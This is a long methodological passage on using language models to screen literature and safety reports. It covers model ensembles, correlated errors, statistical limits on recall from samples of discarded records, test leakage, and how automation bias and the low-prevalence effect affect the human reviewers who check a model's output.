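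Many published reviews don't state how they decided when to stop screening. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews from Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration and the journal *Environmental Evidence* in which software had excluded records automatically. Of these, 57 gave no stopping rule, and only seven discussed the possible biases or limitations of doing so. The tools are part of the reason. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* reports that most available tools have no built-in stopping rule and that researchers have not agreed on one.

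### Combining several readers

A team can also have several models or people judge each item. It can then keep an item if at least one reader selects it, which means discarding it only if all readers reject it. It can also follow the majority, or keep only the items that every reader selects.

Suppose three readers each keep 90% of the relevant items and 10% of the irrelevant ones, and their errors are independent. With 10,000 items, 100 of them relevant, the average results would be:

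| Rule | Relevant items kept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reader alone | 90 | 990 |
| Keep if any of the three keeps it | 99.9 | 2,683 |
| Keep if at least two keep it | 97.2 | 277 |
| Keep only if all three keep it | 72.9 | 10 |

Majority voting seems to be the best option here, with fewer misses and fewer false alarms than one reader alone. When Sciurti and colleagues combined their three small models this way, the majority vote kept all 80 papers that ended up in the three finished reviews, even at a cut-off of 75, where it discarded 86.5% to 96.1% of the other records. But with only 80 papers, the true miss rate could still be almost 4%.

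In the review of resistant bacteria, the majority vote was also less strict than it seems. Llama kept nearly every record, so a record usually needed a vote from only one of the other two models.

Sanghera and colleagues combined models and people in pairs. In their sample of 800 records, 66 pairs found every relevant record when a "keep" from either reader was enough. GPT-3.5 alone also found them all, with a precision of 45.8%, and none of these pairs did better than that. On the full set of 119,695 records, the researchers could pair these 2024 models only with each other, because people had not screened all the records.

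A newer pair of models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better in *Dual-Model LLM Ensemble via Web Chat Interfaces Reaches Near-Perfect Sensitivity*, which tested them on 736 records from 16 Cochrane reviews published in May and June 2025. When a record was kept if either model selected it, the pair found 329 of the 330 included studies. Gemini alone missed between 6 and 18, depending on the run.

The pair also kept about half of the excluded records, whereas GPT-5 alone kept 33% to 38%. Since the researchers compared the models with decisions based on full texts, a careful person reading only the abstracts would probably also have kept some of these records. Still, if the pair kept half of the irrelevant records in a collection of 10,000, people would have about 5,000 left to read, which would take some 125 hours.

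Three models can all reject an abstract that people selected. In *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews*, people had selected 26 abstracts about infections around artificial joints. All three models rejected one of these in one trial and four in another. None of the rejected abstracts came from the 15 studies in the final review, but the researchers tried combining the three models only after seeing the data.

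Requiring every reader to agree lowers recall, and the same thing can happen inside a single model. Huotala and colleagues compared a model's overall decision, made by weighing the criteria together, with one that their software calculated from the model's answers on the separate criteria. Average recall was 41% with the overall decisions and 38% with the calculated ones, which did not improve precision.

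### When readers miss the same items

The benefit of a second reader depends on how many of the first reader's misses it catches. Suppose two readers each find 90 of 100 relevant items. If their errors are independent, keeping every item that either reader selects will find about 99. If eight of each reader's ten misses are the same items, the pair will find 92. The second reader then adds two items instead of about nine, and people still have to read its additional false alarms.

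Three tests allow a direct count of shared misses. The first row comes from the full set of records that Sanghera and colleagues screened, the second from the depression records in *TiAb Review Plugin*, and the third from the Würzburg study of gaze research.

| Pair of models | Relevant records | Missed by each | Missed by both | Expected if independent | Recall of better model | Recall of pair |
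|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 271 | 26 and 66 | 18 | 6 | 90.4% | 93.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.6 | 280 | 18 and 20 | 13 | 1 | 93.6% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 | 316 | 55 and 72 | 21 | 13 | 82.6% | 93.4% |

In all three tests, the models shared more misses than independent errors would produce. The second model recovered about 30% of the better model's misses in the first two tests and about 60% in the third. Some of the shared misses may be mistakes in the reference standard, since two good models will both reject a paper that people wrongly marked as relevant.

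Gemini 3.0 Flash alone would have been a better choice than the pair in the second row, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.6. The pair found 267 relevant records and left people about 552 to read, while Gemini 3.0 Flash found 269 and left about 504. Its tuned settings may have given it a small advantage, but the result is still a reason to compare a pair with the best single model at several cut-offs before paying for two models.

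Two models can agree on most records and still miss different relevant papers. Huotala and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 when two readers always agree. Pairs of models averaged 0.86 on the full benchmark, which corresponds to disagreement on roughly one record in ten. Only 12% of the records were relevant, so the models could have disagreed about many of those and still scored this high. To find out whether models miss the same papers, a team would need to count misses separately from overall agreement.

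Tests on other tasks also find shared errors, but the degree varies widely. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), the correlations between five models' results on 500 calculation problems were lower, at 0.38 to 0.65.

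Majority voting can also fail when models share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not show which one. Screening has an advantage here because a team can keep every item that at least one model selects and let people decide, although this means more reading.

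*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer, which supports using models from different companies to check each other. It also found more overlap between models that were individually more accurate. If that pattern holds, models may become less useful as checks on each other as they improve.

Two later studies found no consistent benefit from mixing model families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which examined models that grade other models' answers, found that retraining one model from a different random starting point helped even less than switching to a different model. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), choosing a checker from another family didn't reduce the overlap in errors. Pairing a model that tended to avoid definite answers with a more decisive one did help,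 though the study tested only six combinations.

The success of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fits this pattern, since GPT-5 was the stricter of the two. But one successful pair could be a coincidence. Before relying on a pair, a team should have both models screen a sample that people have already judged and count how many relevant items both reject.

Sciurti and colleagues recommend pairing the model with a person instead and keeping every record that either selects. The person has to read everything, so the model saves only a second reader's time. For 10,000 records, that still saves about 250 hours.

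## Estimating what lies in the discard pile

When a person reads every item alongside the model, the team can see which relevant items the model rejected. Once the model discards items on its own, staff who use it every day learn how many irrelevant items it keeps, but not how many relevant ones it rejects.

A US federal court made a similar point in August 2026, in a dispute over documents that companies must hand over in a lawsuit. One side wanted the other to recheck the documents it had marked as relevant. *A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied* (Berman, 2026) reports that the court refused because such a check can show that a party handed over too much, but not that anything is missing. Estimating recall requires reading discarded items or testing the screen on items whose relevance is already known.

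### Why checking only the kept items flatters a screen

Medical researchers call this problem partial verification bias. It occurs when people who test positive are more likely to get the definitive check than people who test negative. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, leaving the unchecked cases out of the calculation makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. For example, doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test for prostate cancer is above a threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer.

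The screen from the first section kept 1,085 of 10,000 items, including 95 of the 100 relevant ones, and discarded the other 8,915. If people check only the items it kept, the only relevant items they know of are ones the screen found, so its recall appears to be 100%. Recall would appear to be 100% even if the screen had found only 40 of the 100. Specificity appears to be 0%, because every irrelevant item they checked was a false alarm.

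The Würzburg study of gaze research had a milder form of this bias, which is why Figalová and colleagues call their recall figures "operational." They didn't seek the full text of 209 records, so none of those could count as a miss. If ten of them were eligible, GPT-5.4's recall would fall from 82.6% to about 80%.

### What a clean sample rules out

The remedy is to have people read a random sample of the discards. Suppose they read 300 of the 8,915 and find nothing relevant. The *rule of three* gives a quick upper limit on the share of discards that are relevant. If an event never occurs in n random draws, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials in which no participant had a particular side effect.

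Here the limit is 3/300, or 1%, which would mean about 89 misses among the 8,915 discarded items. The screen found 95 relevant items, so its recall could be as low as 95/(95 + 89), or 52%.

The exact formula comes from the probability of a clean sample. If a share p of the discards is relevant, the chance of drawing n irrelevant ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit:

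p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 draws, the limit is 0.99%. A team that wants 99% confidence can replace 0.05 with 0.01. The formula assumes a very large pile, so it slightly overstates the limit for a small one. Correcting for this pile's actual size gives 87 misses instead of 89, and the lowest recall is still 52%.

| Discards read, none relevant | Most misses still possible | Lowest recall still possible | Reading time at 89 seconds each |
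|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 87 | 52% | 7 hours |
| 1,000 | 25 | 79% | 25 hours |
| 2,000 | 11 | 90% | 49 hours |
| about 3,500 | 5 | 95% | 87 hours |

To confirm a recall of 95%, the team has to rule out six or more misses, which means reading about 3,500 randomly chosen discards and finding none that are relevant. That is more than three times the 1,085 items the screen kept. The screen would probably fail this test even though its recall really is 95%, because with five relevant items in the pile, a random sample of 3,500 discards has only about an 8% chance of including none of them.

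Small samples also produce erratic estimates. A sample of 300 would contain none of the five misses about 84% of the time, and the team would estimate recall at 100%. If it contained one, that item would represent about 30 in the whole pile, and the estimate would drop to 76%. No possible result gives an estimate close to the true 95%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a 2008 simulation study, concluded that the standard corrections work badly when a test has few false negatives, and this instability helps explain why.

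Madeyski and colleagues advise against one common way of calculating such limits because it treats abstracts as independent of each other. They suggest drawing many smaller subsamples from the sample and seeing how much the results vary. Their objection matters less for a single fixed pile, since drawing at random makes the calculation valid however similar the discards are. Subsampling can't help when the sample contains no wrongly discarded items, because no subsample will contain any either. But their warning applies if a team uses this month's sample to judge next month's reports, which may be of a different kind.

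A clean sample is also weaker evidence if the team kept sampling until it got one. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes this as a common practice in document review. If a sample contains a relevant document, the team uses it to retrain the software, reviews more documents and draws another sample. With 87 misses in the pile, a single sample of 300 has a 5% chance of containing none of them. If the extra work finds almost nothing, a team that draws up to five samples has about a 23% chance of getting a clean one. The team should therefore decide in advance how many samples it will draw and what loss it will accept.

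### Discard samples in lawsuits

Lawyers in large US cases call a sample of the discards an elusion test. The elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, which in the 10,000-item example is 5 out of 8,915, or 0.06%. A low rate is not reassuring when relevant items are rare, because even a program that discarded all 10,000 items would have an elusion rate of only 1%.

*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among lawyers on samples of 2,399 documents, the number needed to estimate the elusion rate to within 2 percentage points. Two per cent of the 8,915 discards is 178, almost twice the number of relevant items that the screen found. The margin is this wide because it allows for the worst case, in which about half of the discards are relevant. If all 2,399 were irrelevant, the team could conclude that the screen had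 missed no more than nine relevant items. But Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, warn that samples of this size give only a coarse estimate of recall, which may expose a major failure but can't guarantee success.

An elusion test also overlooks relevant items that the software finds but human reviewers wrongly reject. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave. The elusion sample contained no relevant documents, so the software reported a recall of 100%. An expert then judged a random sample of the whole collection without knowing what had happened to each document, and put recall at 64%. The software had shown many of the missed documents to contract reviewers, who wrongly marked them as irrelevant.

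The article's author works for a company that handles electronic evidence and has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. But in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues also recommend a single sample of the whole collection when a review combines several methods, and three of them work for the company that makes the software Redgrave tested. Courts have not settled on one approach. Judges in lawsuits against Uber and over insulin prices required samples of the documents marked relevant, those that people had read and rejected, and those that nobody had read, but the August 2026 ruling did not require a recheck of documents marked relevant.

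For a safety screen, the most important addition is a sample of the reports that the model kept and a person then rejected. The people who check the sample also shouldn't know how anyone judged the items before. Grossman and Cormack argue that otherwise the estimate could be wrong by any amount. If checkers know that every item comes from the discard pile, they may expect to find nothing. Mixing in some items that the screen kept prevents this.

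Losses also multiply across stages. In an example from Grossman and Cormack, a keyword search finds 70% of the relevant documents, the software keeps 80% of those, and human reviewers recognize 75% of what remains. Overall recall is 42%, but testing the software alone would give a figure of 80%.

### Reading the doubtful discards first

A random sample of the discards consists mostly of items that were never likely to be relevant. If the model gives scores, the team can concentrate on the discards that scored closest to the cut-off. Suppose 915 of the 8,915 discards scored just below it and the rest scored far lower. Reading all 915 takes about 23 hours. If four of the five misses are among them, recall rises to 99%.

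High recall remains hard to prove because most of the uncertainty lies in the other 8,000 discards. Even if a sample of 300 from these contains no relevant items, there could still be about 77 misses, so the lower bound on recall rises only from 52% to 56%. Each relevant item in the sample would add about 27 misses to the estimated total, because the team read only one in 27 of these discards. Reading the doubtful discards therefore helps recover misses but does little to show that few remain. It also recovers little if the model confidently rejects relevant items, as it may when a report describes something unfamiliar.

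### Planting known cases

A team can also plant known relevant items in the incoming stream and count how many the screen keeps. Lewis and colleagues analyse a related method from legal review, in which reviewers first find ten relevant documents by random sampling and then continue the search until it has found all ten. Finding all ten shows with 95% confidence that recall is at least 74%, and finding 14 out of 14 raises that figure to 81%. By the same calculation, confirming a recall of at least 95% requires finding all of 59 known cases, so a single planted case wrongly labelled as relevant could spoil the test.

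These guarantees hold only if the known cases are a random sample of all relevant items. Obtaining such a sample takes a lot of work, because people have to read many irrelevant items to find the relevant ones. In one document category that Lewis and colleagues studied, they would have had to read about 410 irrelevant documents for each relevant one. At a prevalence of 1%, people would have to read about 5,900 randomly chosen items to find 59 relevant ones.

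Reusing old cases or writing new ones takes much less work, but these cases may be easier to recognize than the reports the screen actually misses. In the liver injury example, the most harmful screen discarded every report in which a second drug could have caused the injury. If all the planted reports listed only one drug, that screen could keep every one and still lose half of the real reports. The team should include cases that are hard in different ways, such as reports with two suspected drugs, vague symptoms or missing test results. It can then report recall for each kind, though each figure will be based on fewer cases.

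### Estimating misses from two readers

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch carry a mark. The same method, called *capture-recapture*, can estimate how many relevant items two readers have both missed. If the second reader finds 80% of the items that the first one found, and their errors are independent, the second reader should also have found about 80% of the rest. This gives:

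missed by both ≈ (found only by the first × found only by the second) / found by both

The second reader has to read the first one's discards, so this method saves no reading. It also assumes that the two readers' errors are independent. The Würzburg study published enough counts to check this assumption, because other workflows found some of the eligible records that each pair had missed.

| Pair of readers | Found by both | Found only by the first | Found only by the second | Predicted missed by both | Known to be missed by both |
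|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 run twice | 247 | 14 | 15 | 1 | 40 |
| Four students and GPT-5.4 | 225 | 35 | 36 | 6 | 20 |
| Review lead and GPT-5.4 | 216 | 46 | 45 | 10 | 9 |
| Review lead and four students | 212 | 50 | 48 | 11 | 6 |

The numbers in the last column are minimums, since the records that nobody checked may include eligible ones. Running GPT-5.4 twice gives a useless estimate. By that estimate, the two runs together found 99.7% of the eligible records, but they actually found at most 87%. The estimate for the students and GPT-5.4 together is 98%, while the true figure is at most 94%.

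The predictions for the two pairs that include the review lead are consistent with the known misses. But the review lead also made the final decisions on eligibility, which may have affected the counts. A team with only two readers can't tell from the results whether the readers' errors are independent. When readers tend to overlook the same items, the formula underestimates the misses, so it is safest to treat its result as a minimum.

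*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses a related method to decide when to stop reading. Such estimates don't directly apply to the usual process, in which software keeps selecting the most promising documents, so the paper uses a new way of choosing documents.

### Two tests with few relevant items

The same arithmetic applies to published tests. *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications* (Glaser, Raghu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at the drug company GSK. The researchers gave an unnamed commercial language model 89 abstracts that a safety specialist had already assessed. Of these, 25 contained an adverse event, and the model's answers were 100% accurate.

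With no misses in 25 cases, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 11% for the miss rate. In a collection with 1,000 such abstracts, the model could miss up to about 110, though the true rate may be close to zero. The team also reported perfect results for finding pregnancy information, but only seven articles contained any, so the upper limit for that task is 35%. To show that a model misses fewer than 1% of adverse events, a team would need about 300 abstracts that contain one, and the model would have to find them all.

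Glaser and colleagues see an opportunity to reduce "100% human review of scientific literature over time". Their result is a good reason to run a larger test, but it is too small to justify removing the human reader.

*Validating Large Language Models for Title-Abstract Screening in Low-Prevalence Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes a test with even fewer relevant items. Researchers at the Norwegian Institute for Water Research gave five models from 2024 and early 2025 a random sample of 500 records from a review of urban green space and mental health. People had judged eight of the records relevant, so each miss lowers recall by 12.5 percentage points.

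| Model | Relevant records found | Recall | 95% confidence interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8 of 8 | 100% | 68% to 100% | 70 |
| Mistral Large | 8 of 8 | 100% | 68% to 100% | 149 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 53% to 98% | 61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 53% to 98% | 61 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3 of 8 | 37.5% | 14% to 69% | 10 |

The paper compares five models with a recommended minimum recall of 95%, which only Gemini and Mistral reach. With eight relevant records, a model can reach 95% only by finding all of them. GPT-4.1 missed one, a study from Dhaka. The human reviewers had also been unsure about that study and excluded it after reading the full text. If they had excluded it at the start, GPT-4.1 would have scored 100%.

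The paper describes the decisions of GPT-4.1 and Claude as identical, but its account of their errors shows that they missed different records. Claude rejected a study after wrongly classifying Serbia as a high-income country. Because the models missed different records, keeping every record that either selected would have recovered all eight relevant records. Even the large gap between DeepSeek and Gemini could be due to chance. If the two models were equally good, all five of their disagreements on relevant records would still favour the same model about one time in 16.

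### Enriched test sets and leaked answers

About 28% of the abstracts in the GSK test contained an adverse event, probably a much larger share than in an ordinary literature search. Such an *enriched* test set gives a more precise estimate of recall for the same amount of reading. At the 1.6% prevalence of the Norwegian test, GSK would have had to read about 1,560 abstracts to find 25 relevant ones.

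Enrichment makes recall look too high when the added cases are clearer than typical ones. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* describes this problem in tests of AI for thyroid lumps. Researchers mostly used lumps that surgeons had removed, because only those had a confirmed diagnosis. The AI would probably perform worse on the patients doctors usually see. A safety team that builds its test from well-documented reports could overestimate recall in the same way.

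Enrichment also hides the number of false alarms. The GSK test produced none among the 64 abstracts without an adverse event, but the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 4.6%. At that rate, a collection of 10,000 abstracts, 100 of them relevant, would produce about 450 false alarms, and precision would be about 18%, compared with 100% in the test.

An estimate can also be too high because of *leakage*, where information about the correct answers reaches the model or its designers before the test. The Norwegian researchers refined their instructions after looking at the models' answers on the same 500 records. They mostly fixed general problems such as badly formatted answers, but they acknowledge that the results may be slightly too good. Figalová and colleagues had tested their prompt on 28 of their 1,131 records. When they repeated the analysis without those 28, no recall figure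 changed by more than 0.7 percentage points. A team can avoid this problem by setting aside some records until the instructions are final.

Leakage through a model's training data is harder to detect. The review behind the Norwegian test came out in 2021, before any of the five models, so its list of included studies may have been in their training data. Only one of the 29 papers that Madeyski and colleagues examined reported testing a model on past reviews published after the model's release. Another nine used new reviews whose answers did not exist yet, which is the most reliable protection. A regulator or hospital has an advantage because its newest confidential reports are unlikely to be in any model's training data.

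### Testing again when the model changes

A recall estimate applies to one combination of model, instructions, cut-off and software. In the browser tool's test on animal studies of depression, a team that switched from Gemini 3.0 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash at the same cut-off would have lost almost three times as many relevant records without noticing. Figalová and colleagues point out that providers can also change a model without announcing it. Planting a few cases every week could reveal a large drop in recall, but a small one might go unnoticed for months.

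When a team knows about an update in advance, it can run the new version on old items before switching. People have already read everything the old version kept, so the team can see immediately which of those relevant items the new version would lose. But this comparison favours the old version, because it covers only relevant items that the old version found. To find out whether the new version recovers relevant items that the old one missed, people also have to read the items that only the new version keeps. Items that both versions discard remain unchecked, so the team still needs a fresh sample from the new discard pile.

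## What human reviewers catch after the filter

Sampling the items a model discarded is useful only if reviewers recognize the relevant ones. Human oversight is a standard safeguard against a model's errors, and CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report on AI in drug safety, devotes a chapter to it. How well oversight works depends on which items reviewers read and what they have seen before they decide.

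### Which items people read

Reviewers who read only the items a filter keeps can remove false alarms but can't recover missed items. In *Individual versus group-based interventions*, a review of health programmes, a machine learning tool excluded 3,065 of 6,217 records. Two people checked every record the tool flagged as possibly eligible, but this check could not recover any eligible records among the 3,065. The team read about half of the records, well above the 5% to 35% that the tool's developers recommend, so it may have missed few eligible ones.

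*Effects of Second-Generation Long-Acting Injectable Antipsychotics on Brain Structure in Schizophrenia*, a review of brain scans, added an audit of the records its model excluded. Claude proposed keeping 24 of 687 records and excluding 663. Two reviewers read all 24, and the team rechecked a random 66 of the exclusions and agreed with every one. The paper states that two people screened all the records, but its detailed account describes human checks on only 90. Even with no errors in the sample of 66, as many as 27 records could have been wrongly excluded, which is more than the model kept.

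Alternatively, a person can read everything, with the model as a second reader. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* recommends this use, especially for novices and small teams, because models flagged studies that the human screeners had wrongly excluded.

The screen that receives 10,000 items, 100 of them relevant, allows a comparison. Suppose that a person recognizes 90% of the relevant items they read and that their errors are independent of the model's:

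| What the person reads | Items read | Relevant items found, on average | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the kept items | 1,085 | 85.5 | 27 hours |
| The kept items and 1,000 random discards | 2,085 | 86.0 | 52 hours |
| Everything, without the model | 10,000 | 90.0 | 247 hours |
| Everything, with the model as second reader | 10,000 | 99.5 | 247 hours |

When a person reads only the items the model kept, the two together find fewer relevant items than either would alone, because both must mark an item relevant. The audit recovers almost no missed items directly, so it is useful for revealing a bad screen. The last row counts an item as found if either reader marks it relevant, and it leaves out the time needed to settle disagreements.

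### Why people overlook rare items

The assumption that a person recognizes 90% of relevant items may be too generous when those items are rare. People tend to miss things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with simulated baggage checks. The miss rate was four times as high when 1% of the bags contained a target as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Rich and colleagues found in 2008 that the effect persists even when a simple visual feature sets the target apart. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when at most a tenth of the images contain one, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, which cites both teams.

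Experts at work show a similar pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of all the mammograms they read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the 50 added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The clinic and the test session differed in other ways, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap.

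Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much stronger evidence before answering "present", but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift may be too high. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to mind wandering.

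The effect doesn't appear in every test. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

### Whether the effect applies to reading text

In all the comparisons that Caruso and colleagues combined, participants searched medical images, baggage, objects, shapes or letters, not prose. Someone screening abstracts reads a text and decides whether it fits a category. When people sort items into categories without learning whether they were right, making one category rarer can lead them to apply it more loosely, the opposite of the low-prevalence effect.

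Feedback seems to matter in visual tasks too. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments with faces, blood cells and road hazards in which people became stricter about rare targets only when they got feedback. Screeners seldom learn whether they were right to reject an abstract, so the effect may be weaker or absent for them. But radiologists seldom get immediate feedback either, and they still missed many more cancers in the clinic. A direct test would put the same relevant abstracts in one collection where they are rare and in another where they are common.

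If the effect applies to text, a filter helps the people who read the kept items but makes it harder to audit the discards. In the 10,000-item example, 1% of the incoming items are relevant, compared with almost 9% of the kept items and 0.06% of the discards. An auditor who reads 300 random discards a month would see a relevant one about twice a year.

In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used data from millions of searches to study very rare targets. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found illegal items 92% of the time when that kind of item appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of the time when it appeared in fewer than 0.15%.

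If auditors did equally badly, a clean sample would be much less reassuring. If they found nothing relevant in 300 discards, the pile could still hold about 330 misses instead of 89, and the screen's recall could be as low as 22%. Text may well be easier to judge than a crowded image, but a team can test its auditors by adding known relevant items to the sample and counting how many they recognize. The added items also raise prevalence, which may make the auditors more alert.

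### When the model's verdict sways the reader

People who see the model's answer before they decide also risk *automation bias*, the habit of relying too heavily on a machine's output and discounting evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it, overlooking problems that a system fails to flag and acting on its incorrect advice. Both can cause reviewers to miss signals during screening.

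The closest test is *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), in which 977 students, graduates and professionals screened abstracts. The AI's appraisals consistently biased their decisions. Journal prestige had little influence, except that people included more irrelevant abstracts when those abstracts carried a prestigious journal's name.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people catch different kinds of error. In its experiment, 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the answers themselves and made some wrong. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when they had to apply the rules for what counted as a valid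 figure. A model that misapplies an eligibility criterion makes a similar error. However, every participant saw supposed AI answers, so they may have missed some errors because the task was hard, rather than because they relied on the AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so part of each drop reflects the loss of good advice rather than the effect of bad advice.

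In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians descriptions of patients with severe breathing problems. On decisions where the AI tended to be wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without its predictions and 50% of the time after seeing them. They failed to give 31% of necessary treatments without the predictions and 41% with them.

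The researchers also tried hiding the predictions that were likely to be wrong and telling clinicians that the model deferred to them. Accuracy partly recovered, to 55%, but clinicians still failed to give 42% of the necessary treatments. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. The increase was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and 2 points among those who had, although the study was too small to compare these groups reliably. A screen that labels doubtful reports "model uncertain" could have the same effect. Placing those reports unlabelled among the kept items might avoid it.

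A ranked list also acts as advice, because reviewers know that the model rated the items near the bottom as unlikely to be relevant. *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* notes the concern that a record's position could influence whether reviewers include it.

Other studies found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which AI help multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about two and a half. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and someone did worse by adopting its mistake in only 12 of those. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many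 of the nine used online workers with little at stake.

Advice that is usually right can therefore improve decisions overall while making its rare errors harder to catch. In the 10,000-item example, a person who reads everything without seeing the model's answers would find 4.5 of its five misses on average. If they saw the answers and were swayed as strongly as the inexperienced radiologists were, they would find only one, and most of the benefit of 247 hours of reading would be lost.

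### Deciding before seeing the answer

The simplest remedy is to record the person's decision before showing them the model's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI's estimate. They changed their answer on whether the share exceeded 25% in only 67 of 560 assessments, but 38 of those changes replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one, and 29 did the reverse. Time pressure didn't make harmful changes more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

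The experiment had no group that saw the AI's estimate from the start, so it can't show how much deciding first helped. It does show that people may abandon a correct answer after seeing the estimate. A screening team can prevent this by keeping every item the person first selected, whatever the model's answer. This works only if the person reads the items the model would discard.

### Planting rare items and wrong answers

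Planted relevant items can improve detection as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked people to find a letter T among similar shapes. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary images. People found a larger share of these Ts, without more false alarms, when the researchers mixed 50 extra images containing a T into 250 ordinary ones and showed them where the T was after each extra image.

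The benefit did not extend to other kinds of target. When people searched for both T and O but the planted images contained only one, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that planting draws attention to features of the planted target and does not make people search more thoroughly. A safety team that plants only well-known side effects may therefore not help its staff notice an unfamiliar one.

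Planting cases may also be no better than adding a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports a simulation of breast screening in which planted cases did not raise sensitivity above that of two readers. Many other remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. Becker and colleagues list filming the searchers, making them wait before answering, and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at.

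Another idea is to plant wrong answers from the model to keep reviewers sceptical. Beck and colleagues showed half of their participants three wrong answers at the start and the other half three correct ones. This made no difference to how many later errors they caught. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help either. People with more negative attitudes to AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct answers, which would be a good trade for a safety screen.

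### Showing the passage and rotating staff

Showing the text behind the model's decision should make the decision easier to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI when its answers are harder to verify, but also that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Explanations are least useful when the model overlooked the decisive sentence, because it will then display a different passage.

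Giving reviewers a summary without a verdict may work better. In *Generative AI-assisted Screening Improves Efficiency in Neurology Systematic Reviews*, Vallamchetla, Abdelkader and colleagues had four trainees screen the same 1,003 articles. Two used AI summaries of each study's patients, treatment and design. They found every relevant article, in 90 and 116 minutes. The other two found 88% and 92% of the relevant articles and took more than six hours each. The percentages imply that about 25 articles were relevant, so the unassisted trainees missed only three and two. With four people, the difference could easily reflect who was in each group.

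The effort required to disagree also affects what reviewers catch. When Beck and colleagues made participants supply the correct figure for every answer they marked as wrong, participants rejected fewer answers and missed more errors. Overall accuracy didn't fall, because they also rejected fewer correct answers. This suggests that reviewers should be able to restore a discarded item with one click and no written justification.

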